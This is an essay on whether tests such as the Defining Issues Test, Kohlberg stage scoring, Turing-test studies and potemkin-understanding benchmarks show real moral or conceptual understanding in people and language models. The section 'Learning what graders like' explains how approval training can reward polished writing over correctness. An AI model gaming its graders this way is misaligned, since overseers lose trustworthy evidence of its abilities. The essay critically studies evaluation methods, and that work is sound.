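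Rest and colleagues list several other signs of validity. In mixed samples, education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores. Scores rise considerably during college, and courses in which people discuss dilemmas raise them moderately. In one review, scores were significantly related to 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and good professional decisions. Scores are also fairly reliable, with coefficients of around 0.8. The trends with education would appear if students were learning to reason better, but also if they were only picking up the vocabulary of seminars.

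High scores on the Defining Issues Test might also reflect skill with words. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) found that exceptionally gifted adolescents scored higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Rest and colleagues replied that test scores still correlated at 0.51 with moral comprehension after they controlled for general ability. The test therefore probably measures more than verbal skill.

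They also developed a newer score, N2, which depends partly on how much lower a person rates items from stages 2 and 3 than postconventional ones. N2 distinguished people with different levels of education better than the P score did, as the sorting results suggested it would. Someone who picks every grand phrase but can't see what is wrong with the simpler items will gain less from N2.

### Answering as somebody else

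In 1983 the psychologists Emler, Renwick and Malone had students take the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as they thought a conservative or a left-wing radical would. Right-wing students got higher scores for postconventional reasoning when they answered as radicals. They should not have been able to do this if their original scores had reflected the limit of their ability. Emler and colleagues concluded that differences between adults on the test are mainly differences in political outlook.

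A student who answers as a radical is a deliberate mimic, and the meaningless items probably won't expose her, since she wouldn't expect a radical to choose nonsense. She may have understood the postconventional arguments all along and thought them less important than law and order, in which case her original score was too low as a measure of understanding. Or she may know which phrases radicals like without knowing why, in which case her new score is too high. The researchers could have found out which by asking her to paraphrase the items she chose.

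In an earlier study, Colin McGeorge (1975) asked people to make themselves look as good as possible, and found that they could lower their scores on purpose but not raise them. This is compatible with Emler's result, because people who want to look good may give the answers they already think best, whereas people told to answer as a radical know what to change. Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, had 75 politically active young adults answer from their own political perspective and a contrasting one, and interpreted the results as supporting Emler. Markoulis also discussed whether the instructions might have affected how people responded.

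Darcia Narvaez and colleagues replied in 1999 that moral judgment and political outlook are related but distinct. They used test scores, political identity and religious fundamentalism together to predict people's views on issues such as free speech and abortion, and found that each improved the prediction beyond what the other two provided. Rest and colleagues got the same result with nearly 200 students. On a scale that makes the three predictors comparable, the coefficients, ignoring sign, were 0.48 for the second edition of the test, 0.23 for political identity and 0.14 for fundamentalism. They compare moral judgment and political outlook to height and weight, which are correlated without being the same thing.

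However, participants gave their political identity as a single number from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative). The questionnaire on public issues was about civil liberties, and its designer had kept the items that best separated a group known for defending them from a group that defended them more selectively. A more detailed test of political outlook would also have improved the prediction. The reply shows that the Defining Issues Test measures more than whether people call themselves liberal, but it doesn't explain how the right-wing students raised their scores.

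### Language models and postconventional language

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six dilemmas to 13 language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the answer a moral philosopher would give, and collected more than 600 responses. Another language model assigned each response to one of Kohlberg's stages of moral development. It placed 86% of the responses at stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for people. The researchers put most people at stage 4 or below. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17.

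Some models chose actions that did not seem to fit the reasons they gave. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and found it most pronounced in medium-sized models such as Llama 4 Scout. They suggest that training for approval has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it, which they call "moral ventriloquism". They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't prove this training is the cause.

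The study leaves little doubt that these models use postconventional language, but it is harder to tell whether they understand it, partly because the dilemmas are so famous. Heinz and the trolley problem appear in many textbooks, often alongside sample answers for each stage, so a language model could have learned what a stage 5 answer looks like. It might also be able to reason about a dilemma it had never seen, but this study can't show that. New dilemmas aren't necessarily hard to write. Rest and colleagues were surprised by how quickly they could replace theirs, and the new ones worked about as well.

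Another weakness is that the judging model saw only a finished answer. Kohlberg's interviewers asked follow-up questions because people at different stages use the same words. Kasat and colleagues tried three judges and got similar average stages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but the judges could still have disagreed about individual answers, and all three may have given too much credit for words like "dignity". Kasat and colleagues recommend checking the scores against human ones.

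The comparison with people also assumes that a model which really learned to reason morally would follow the human path, with larger models at higher stages and most near stage 4. But size in a model does not correspond to age in a person, because small and large models both learn from adult writing. That writing includes a great deal of philosophy, and someone who learned ethics mainly from philosophy books might well skip the language of stage 4. The figures for people are uncertain too. Kasat and colleagues take them partly from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected choices about accidents involving self-driving cars and did not measure Kohlberg's stages. Interview studies support the view that stage 5 is rare, but people look more advanced when they only have to recognise an argument. For example, the graduate and professional students who took the Defining Issues Test gave more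 than half their points to postconventional items.

Kasat and colleagues also treat the models' reasoning at nearly the same stage in every dilemma as evidence against them. Kohlberg took such consistency as a sign that a stage was a general way of thinking, and his participants gave answers at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. The models' decisions did depend on the dilemma. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the stolen food case and followed it in the one about a doctor telling the truth.

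Several of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The paper measures how far the models' distribution of responses across stages diverges from people's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It reports a range of 0.20 to 0.76 across the models in one place but states in another that all of them exceed 0.60. The percentages for all responses combined imply a divergence of about 0.36, although the average of the models' separate divergences can be higher. One table puts 10% of responses at stage 4, but a chart shows stage 4 responses from only two models, at about 11% of each model's responses, which would be less than 2% of the total. The paper also states that a model specialised for coding, with less training in moral language, had a lower average stage than comparable general models. But in the paper's own table that model scored 5.33, while a general model of similar size from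 the same developer scored 5.00. The first two discrepancies don't affect the finding that high stages dominate, but the third removes some of the evidence that training for approval is responsible.

Decoupling between a model's reasons and its choice would be the best evidence of mimicry if the researchers had measured it well. In their analysis of individual models, they treat breaking the rule as the principled choice that should accompany high-stage reasons. But Kohlberg thought people at any stage could choose either side, and Boom and colleagues took reasons against stealing the drug from his scoring manual for every stage from 1 to 5. A model that gives a stage 5 argument for obeying the law may therefore be consistent. To establish a mismatch, someone would have to read the argument and check whether it supports the choice.

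Kasat and colleagues propose a better test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the reasoning that sounds most advanced conflicts with the correct action. A tester could apply this to the cake example by writing an eloquent appeal to equal dignity in favour of equal slices, and a plain remark that one child has already eaten two. A speaker who judges by sound will choose equal slices. The tester would also need a version in which the eloquent appeal supports the right answer, to rule out a speaker who prefers plain language.

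## Why can a system pass a test of understanding without understanding?

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person. The test looks hard to pass by imitation alone because the judge makes up all the questions. For example, a judge who suspects that a speaker is reciting phrases about fairness can ask how to share a cake in a situation that nobody has described before.

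### Passing for human

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran Turing's test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In five-minute conversations, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa 3.1 56%. Random guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. The judges could spot a weak imitator: they chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time. In a later study with 15-minute conversations, the figures were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa 3.1 and 17% for ELIZA.

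The successful models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When they were told only to seem human and given some background information, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa 3.1 to 38%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Instructions to play a persona can hardly have doubled GPT-4.5's understanding, so the test must be sensitive to something other than understanding.

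In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, the judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often based their choices on style, such as a typo. Some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Judges who picked a witness because it didn't know something tended to be right, so a model could lose by knowing too much. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human being.

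Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Turing's test is a reasonable measure of the ability to imitate people in a short chat, but a poor measure of whether someone has mastered "fair", because few judges ask about fairness or similar concepts, and a philosopher who answered in perfect paragraphs might be judged less human than GPT-4.5. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine would understand if no judge could ever tell it from a person, but these models only had to pass as human for 15 minutes, which is a much weaker test.

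### Preferring the machine's moral explanations

A machine could also fail a moral version of Turing's test by giving better answers than a person. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues therefore suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which answer is morally better. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tried both versions on 286 American adults. Each participant read ten pairs of short explanations of why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair, and the other was among the best from a class of 68 undergraduates.

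At first the participants didn't know that a machine was involved, and only seven guessed it. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy, though not more compassionate, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test. The overall preference was consistent but modest, with a median of 1.4 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 10 (choosing the machine every time). The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written half of the explanations and asked the participants to identify them. GPT-4 failed this second test, because 80% of the participants identified the chatbot's explanations more than half the time.

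The wording may have contributed to both results. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and 70% of participants said they noticed a difference in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the high ratings to style.

People's beliefs about who wrote an answer also affect how they judge it. In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), which used answers from two older OpenAI models, participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. They agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not this was true. Length, typos and words like "I" influenced what they believed.

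*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

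Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave similar comparisons to academics, clergy, business students and the general public. Participants who didn't know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 57% of the time. Among the academics and clergy, the figure was 55.5%, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so that preference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 had received one of Appiah's replies as an example of his style.

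These results show that many readers, probably including some well-informed ones, find the models' moral advice at least as good as a columnist's. That matters to anyone who wants advice, but good advice can come from a source that understands nothing. A printed collection of Appiah's columns has better advice than most people could give on any dilemma it contains. None of the readers could ask a follow-up question, and the people in Rest's early studies preferred moral arguments that they couldn't paraphrase. GPT-4 would write better explanations than the six-year-old with the cake, but that wouldn't be a reason to think she understands fairness less well.

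### Why exams work on people

Schools also judge pupils by a few finished answers, and this usually works. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the many possible ways, and do so systematically. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher who knows the common mistakes can write questions to catch them.

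To state this precisely, let *X* be the set of all pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each of them the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *H* the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of items for which the following holds:

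if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who gets every item in the keystone set *S* right must have the correct interpretation of the concept, *f*\*. The set also works on models if they can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people can. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every item in *S* right but its interpretation differs from *f*\*. The name comes from the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have put up to impress Catherine the Great.

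Suppose that Tom and Ana like cake equally and neither helped to bake it, and that a division is fair if it evens out what they have had over two days. Suppose also that people misunderstand "fair" in only three ways. Some think it means equal slices today, some think it means whatever the adult decides, and some think it means anything that nobody complains about. A tester asks whether these divisions are fair:

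1. Tom had cake yesterday and Ana had none. Today their grandmother gives Ana the bigger slice, and Tom complains.
2. Neither had cake yesterday. Their grandmother gives Tom the bigger slice, and nobody complains.

| Meaning given to "fair" | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evens things out (correct) | fair | unfair |
| Equal slices today | unfair | unfair |
| Whatever the adult decides | fair | fair |
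| Whatever nobody complains about | unfair | fair |
| Bigger slice to the first name in the alphabet | fair | unfair |

The two questions form a keystone set because each of the three human misreadings gives a wrong answer to at least one of them, and neither question alone would catch all three. But the alphabetical reading answers both correctly. No child would think that fairness depends on the alphabet, but a system might learn this rule from examples in which Ana always happened to deserve more. It would then wrongly judge it fair for the grandmother to give Ana the bigger slice when neither child had eaten cake yesterday.

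Adding that case to the test would catch the alphabetical reading but not all the other strange ones. If there were only 20 possible yes-or-no questions about cake, there would be 2^20 (1,048,576) ways to answer them. Two correct answers leave 2^18 (262,144) of these, and all but one include a wrong answer. Each further question only halves the number. People are easy to test because they show almost none of these patterns. Models' mistakes presumably have some structure too, so a tester who knew their typical misreadings could write a keystone set for them. For a similar reason, it is hard to compare people's and models' scores on the Rasch model.

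### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it offered a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues looked for more cases like this with 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, to define each concept and then to use it by classifying examples, generating an example that met certain conditions, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

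The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but by the researchers' measure, they often failed to use the concepts they could define. For correctly defined concepts, this measure, called the "potemkin rate", averaged 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing.

The classification rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the answers were wrong, though it is easy to misread as 55%. Guessing would get half of those questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 the score for guessing. Doubling is a legitimate way to show how far the models were from guessing, but they should also have reported the plain error rate. The rates for generation and editing needed no such adjustment, so the models failed about 40% of those tasks.

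A bigger weakness is that no people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the one about rhyme is convincing. Other items were less clear, such as those on biases, where the models classified posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with something because of what you have already spent on it) might disagree with them about a particular post.

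Students also memorise definitions. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) points out that someone can get perfect marks in an exam and still lack understanding. This doesn't strictly refute the theory, because a question that students can answer by rote doesn't belong in a keystone set, but it makes a definition a doubtful choice of keystone. The theory also assumes that all of a person's answers come from one interpretation, whereas a student who has memorised a definition may have no interpretation that connects it with examples.

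Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by requiring some correct classifications as well as the definition. Even then, the models did only slightly better on ten further questions. But a model counted as understanding a concept only if it got all ten right, and someone with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly would do that about 60% of the time.

The researchers also asked nine models whether the examples they had given of a concept were really examples of it. The scores for this test were also doubled, and without the doubling, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. GPT-4o's contradictions suggest that it had no single interpretation of some of the concepts.

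In a more general procedure, models answered questions from the MMLU benchmark. For each question a model got right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded versions of the answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the grades were unexpected. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because an unexpected grade means the model made a mistake in either answering or grading, and some mistakes go undetected. But a model could also add to the total by failing to make a deliberately wrong answer wrong enough. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on this measure, although it was much better at recognising its own examples, so the two procedures probably measure different weaknesses.

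*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the rhyme case differently. People who can explain a task can usually do it too. A model might have both abilities without any connection between them, and its understanding would then be poorly integrated but not an illusion. The paper adds that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model lacks the relevant internal machinery or has it and fails to use it. The difference wouldn't help a user who needs a rhyme, but it would matter to someone trying to fix the model.

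### Grid puzzles and newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the 32 concepts on models from 2026. The closest is Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, who adapted the method to the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models five further tasks for each puzzle:

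- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs follows it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from the second grid to a possible first one.

On 400 public puzzles, the models solved between 63% and 89% in the usual format, but passed all five further tasks on only 21% to 58%. Part of the drop comes from requiring a pass on every task, since a model with an independent 90% chance on each would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models passed all five more often than their scores on each task would predict under independence, because some puzzles were easy on every task.

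Repeated testing better shows how secure the models' grasp was. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything, using ten new sets of examples for each. It passed 70% of these sets on average, and failed at least one for 15 of the 20 puzzles. People also make mistakes when they repeat a task many times, and there are no human results for comparison. The researchers mostly gave the models little time to reason, and stronger models have come out since.

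Models also made mistakes about rules for which they had written a correct program, much as GPT-4o failed to use a rhyme scheme it could explain. Beger and colleagues stress that, on the public puzzles, such wrong answers agreed with the model's program only 21% of the time. This figure adds little, since a wrong answer will rarely agree with a correct program.

Models can have difficulty even recognising a correct definition. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers gave models deliberately falsified definitions, and all the models accepted 69 of them. Most of these lacked a necessary part. One described a standby component taking over after a failure, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. Sometimes a model identified the problem in its reasoning but still accepted the definition.

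### Questions the model has already seen

A model that saw both cake questions and their answers in training can pass the test no matter what it takes "fair" to mean. Researchers call this contamination. Questions that ask for definitions are especially vulnerable. A standard definition of a haiku, for example, appears in many books and websites, so a model may be able to reproduce it without having learned anything about poems.

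Anthropic has reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC puzzles, and Beger and colleagues think other leading models have probably seen them too. As a control, they wrote 50 new puzzles. The share of puzzles on which models passed all five tasks fell from 21–58% to 1–8% on the new set.

Some of this drop may be due to difficulty, since the researchers think their puzzles are harder than the public ones. They kept a puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it solved it, which is a very rough check. A stricter control would be to give both sets to many people. If people did equally well on both but models did much worse on the new set, difficulty could not easily explain the difference.

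Another check tested directly for copying. When the models had to make up a new pair for a public puzzle, some of their successful pairs exactly matched ones in an existing collection of examples. Excluding these matches lowered the models' success rates by 3.4 to 7.6 percentage points. Some matches may be coincidences, because the models often chose the simplest possible example, and a simple rule allows only a few very simple examples.

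Meincke and colleagues used only dilemmas that the *New York Times* had published after the release of GPT-4, so the model can't have learned Appiah's replies to them. They point out that an earlier study of GPT-4o lacked this safeguard for at least some of its dilemmas. Readers still liked GPT-4's advice on the new dilemmas, which memorised replies can't explain, but the model could have adapted advice about similar quarrels.

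New test questions stop being new to a model once they are in its training data. Beger and colleagues have published their 50 puzzles, so developers may train later models on them.

### Learning what graders like

A model trained for approval can score well without understanding, even on questions that nobody has asked before. Suppose a grader adds one point to an answer for polished writing and subtracts one for a moral mistake, but notices only a quarter of the mistakes. A model that makes one mistake in every answer would gain an average of 0.25 points by correcting it, and a full point by polishing its writing. Training would therefore reward polish four times as much as correctness. This can happen even if the model doesn't seek approval, because training strengthens whatever behavior has earned points.

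The studies in which people rated moral advice are harder to interpret because developers had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o partly on human preferences between answers, which is also what the studies measured. If the raters in both cases liked confident, well-organised prose, a high rating partly shows that the training worked. Testing with new dilemmas would not reveal the problem, since a model can write in the same style about anything.

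Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas for models in which the most advanced-sounding argument supports the wrong answer. A tester could give raters the same kind of dilemma. If they prefer that argument to a plain and correct one, their approval is poor evidence that an argument's author understands the issue.

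## Can someone apply a value word correctly without sharing the value?

An atheist who studies religion can often tell which acts a sect will call blasphemous, though he sees nothing wrong with any of them. It is less clear whether he has to understand what offends the believers or could rely on a list of signs, and whether anyone could do this for every value word. If nobody can apply "fair" to new cases without at least understanding why people care about fairness, then testers can treat correct verdicts on new cases as good evidence of that understanding.

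### An outsider with kitchen scales

"Blasphemous", "cruel" and "brave" express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate an act. Thin concepts, such as "wrong", do little except evaluate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, adapting it from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description". "Fair" seems to fall between thick and thin. It describes less than "brave" does, but it still describes something, because many good things, such as a sunny morning, are neither fair nor unfair in the moral sense.

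Non-cognitivists hold that a value judgment mainly expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than a belief that could be true or false. Some of them divide "brave" into a neutral description (roughly, facing danger for the sake of a goal) and approval of whatever fits it. John McDowell attacked this account in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). He pointed out that if this division always works, someone who has no idea why people admire bravery could still learn the word just by finding the neutral part and looking for it in new cases.

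Such an outsider might study how a family uses "fair". He comes from a place where nobody cares how one person's share compares with another's, and he doesn't try to work out why this family does. He can weigh and time things for as long as he likes. One day the children call equal slices fair. Another day they call unequal slices fair because one of them had none the day before. They also call it fair to draw lots for the last slice, to serve customers at the bakery in the order they arrived, and to hear both children before deciding who broke a plate. His measurements may reveal nothing that all these cases share and the unfair ones lack. McDowell thought that seeing why such cases belong together might require understanding the word itself. Philosophers call this lack of a neutral pattern "shapelessness".

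Fairness could be shapeless and still depend entirely on other facts. If two divisions of a cake are alike in every other way, including what the children ate the day before, they can't differ in fairness. But McDowell argued, in a passage quoted in Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context*, that this dependence doesn't guarantee a pattern that would let anyone apply the word to new cases. The verdict on Monday's division must also hold for an exact repeat of it, but Wednesday's division will always differ in some way.

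Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs McDowell's case against non-cognitivism from four premises. In simpler words, they are:

1. People can apply at least some value words correctly or incorrectly, and are not just venting their feelings.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, people can do this only with words that pick out a feature of the world that is there whatever anyone values.
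3. If a word picks out such a feature, an outsider could in principle learn to apply it without understanding the values of the people who use it.
4. No such outsider could learn to apply some of the value words in premise 1.

By premise 3, the words in premise 4 can't pick out value-free features. If non-cognitivism were true, premise 2 would then imply that nobody can apply these words correctly or incorrectly. But by premise 1, people can, so non-cognitivism is false.

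McDowell expected premise 4 to meet the most resistance, and supported it partly with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. Any finite set of past uses fits many different rules that give different answers in the next case. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, raise the same problem for language models and conclude that a benchmark of fixed cases can't by itself establish that a model has grasped a meaning. For example, the rule that the bigger slice goes to the first name in the alphabet gave the right answers to both cake questions in the keystone set.

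Blomberg thinks McDowell's argument is better without this support, because the problem about rules affects every word, including "red" and "plus". If past use never settles new cases, an outsider might go wrong even with a word that picks out a plain feature, which casts doubt on premise 3. Väyrynen has a related worry about shapelessness. For all anyone knows, the various states that count as pain in different creatures have no physical pattern in common either. An outsider who knew only physics might then be unable to extend the word "pain" to new cases, and this would not show anything special about values.

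### Understanding a value without holding it

Williams agreed that the outsider with the scales would fail, but he thought an anthropologist could learn to anticipate how people will use a value word without coming to share their values. To do so, she has to "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point", in his words.

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives the example of a Chinese man, no longer young, who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. His neighbours regard this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several performances, notice everything they have in common, and still have no idea why the neighbours regard them that way. An anthropologist who learns what grown children owe their parents in this community, and why making parents laugh honours them, might correctly expect the neighbours to call it filial piety when a man lets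 his mother win at cards. The anthropologist could expect this without thinking that she ought to dance for her own parents.

McDowell accepted that someone could predict how a community will use a value word without sharing the community's admiration. He objected only to the idea that a person could do this without even trying to make sense of that admiration. So for both McDowell and Williams, applying a value word correctly requires some understanding of the value but not commitment to it. Blomberg finds the line between understanding and commitment unclear. If grasping the point of "pious" is neither approving of piety nor having a neutral description of it, McDowell and Williams still have to explain what grasping it involves.

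R. M. Hare, a non-cognitivist, thought the anthropologist's effort unnecessary. He imagined a hard-bitten man who recognises the qualities that people call kind but doesn't value them. If this man meets someone with slightly different qualities and is confident that others will esteem them too, he can predict that they will call that person kind. Hare concluded that premise 4 is false. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes the point in dispute, that these are neutral qualities with something in common. The hard-bitten man also seems to need a good sense of what other people esteem, which makes him look more like the anthropologist than like the man with the scales.

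Simon Blackburn, another non-cognitivist, rejected premise 2 instead. People laugh at many things, and Blackburn saw no reason to expect everything funny to share a feature that an outsider could detect. In his view, consistency in ethics only requires people to be troubled when they react differently to two cases and can't find any difference between them. A grandmother who calls one unequal division fair and another unfair has to be able to point to something that distinguishes them, such as who ate cake yesterday, but she doesn't need a feature shared by everything she has called fair. This seems a good answer to McDowell, because it allows for mistakes without requiring a neutral pattern. Blackburn also thought that "cruel" and "courageous" do have such a pattern, and that words with one are easier to teach and learn.

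An outsider's failure to apply a value word correctly wouldn't prove that its description and evaluation are inseparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes analyses on which "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of how it puts oneself first". This meaning has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, but a person needs the evaluation to know which acts of putting oneself first are selfish, since eating one's own lunch usually isn't. An outsider with only the descriptive part would apply the word far too widely.

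### A language model as the outsider

Suppose a language model correctly sorts thousands of new acts into cruel and not cruel. It has no pets and has never been hurt, so it may seem to be an outsider doing what McDowell said no outsider could do. Philosophers appear to have written little about this particular question. Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025), in *Can Machines Act Ethically?*, discuss machines in connection with McDowell's related claim that no set of rules can capture a moral outlook. Blomberg mentions Jonathan Dancy's 1998 suggestion that neural networks show how a natural creature could master even a shapeless concept.

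The model's success might mean that cruel acts share a pattern that can be described in neutral terms after all. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people's success shows this. People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to new ones, and the best explanation, they argued, is that people have recognized something the examples share, however complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports a similar argument, that nobody could become skilled at judging new cases unless a finite number of considerations affected those cases in regular ways.

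Tsu objects that people may learn a concept from its typical members. People recognise robins as birds faster than they do penguins, which suggests that they compare new animals with typical birds instead of checking for a feature that all birds have. This weakens the inference to a shared feature, but it wouldn't save premise 4. An outsider who could calculate how closely a new act resembles typical cruel ones would not need a shared feature. But he would need to know which resemblances count, since a vet's injection resembles a stabbing in many ways, and McDowell's supporters will say that only someone who understands the point of the word knows that.

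The fact that a model turns text into verdicts by arithmetic also proves little. A person who understands cruelty also gets from what she sees to what she says by a physical process in her brain, and McDowell never denied this. A calculation with billions of numbers does not obviously give the neutral pattern he had in mind, because the only way to describe what it tracks may be "what people call cruel".

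The other explanation is that the model has partly acquired the outlook. Its training text includes novels, quarrels, apologies and court reports, in which people who care about cruelty explain what is cruel and why. The descriptions it has to classify often help too, because someone who writes that a boy "tormented" a cat has already judged the act cruel. A model trained this way is closer to the anthropologist, and McDowell's argument allows that she can succeed.

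Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this explanation in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They took a small model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and trained copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good answers to harmful requests of a single kind, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had revised those answers to fit one of four outlooks: judging acts by their consequences, following strict duties, cultivating virtues, or serving human authority.

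The copies became safer on kinds of request that the researchers had filtered out of their training, which a general habit of refusing could explain. But they also tended to endorse statements that fitted their outlook. For example, the copy trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with beliefs about strict duty. Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that models learn to simulate many characters and perspectives from human writing, and that a little further training brings one of them out. If so, the model handles new cases by drawing on a perspective rather than a list of features. However, endorsing statements about ethics is not the same as applying "cruel" to an unfamiliar act, and some outlooks carried over better than others.

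A fair test of premise 4 would need a system that had never read anything about cruelty. It would learn from neutral descriptions of acts, each labelled only "cruel" or "not cruel", and then classify acts of a new kind. Success would count heavily against McDowell. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the system might have had too few examples. Even the neutral descriptions could convey some of the outlook, because whoever wrote them would have to decide to mention the cat's cries and leave out the colour of the carpet.

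*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) gives a reason to deny that the model understands, even if it classifies everything correctly. On its reading of Wittgenstein, a machine can produce the right sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where other people can correct a person's answers and ask for a justification. Users do correct chatbots and ask them for reasons, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why those exchanges don't count.

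### Knowing that it is wrong and not caring

People can reject the value behind a thick word and still understand the word. Someone who thinks there is nothing bad about selfishness can still tell which acts are selfish, and may avoid the word or say it ironically. It is harder to take this attitude to "wrong". A man who says that stealing is wrong, but that he sees nothing against it, seems to be taking back what he just said.

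Philosophers use "amoralist" for a person who makes moral judgments but is completely unmoved by them. An example would be a sports club treasurer who can say which ways of sharing the prize money would be fair and give good reasons. He says it would be wrong to keep it all himself, then keeps it without reluctance. He isn't weak-willed or depressed, and unlike the manager who pretends to care about fair bonuses, he doesn't hide his indifference.

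According to motivational internalism, moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. If this is true, the treasurer hasn't made a moral judgment, whatever he says. Externalists take people like him as evidence that internalism is false. Bromwich argues in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* that such examples give no reason to reject internalism, or even to modify it.

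Hare had suggested in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that an unmoved speaker might be using a value word in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what others value. On this account, when the treasurer says that keeping the money would be wrong, he means only that people call that sort of thing "wrong". His statement may be true as a report of other people's standards.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compared the amoralist to a person blind from birth who has an instrument that detects the colour of a surface and signals it through her skin. With practice she could call tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as anyone. Many people would still hesitate to say that she had fully mastered the word "red", because she has never seen the colour. Smith concluded that reliable use doesn't settle whether a speaker has mastered a term. In his view, amoralists try to make moral judgments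 and fail. He allowed that people can make real moral judgments and be unmoved because of something like depression, but he counted this as a failure of practical rationality.

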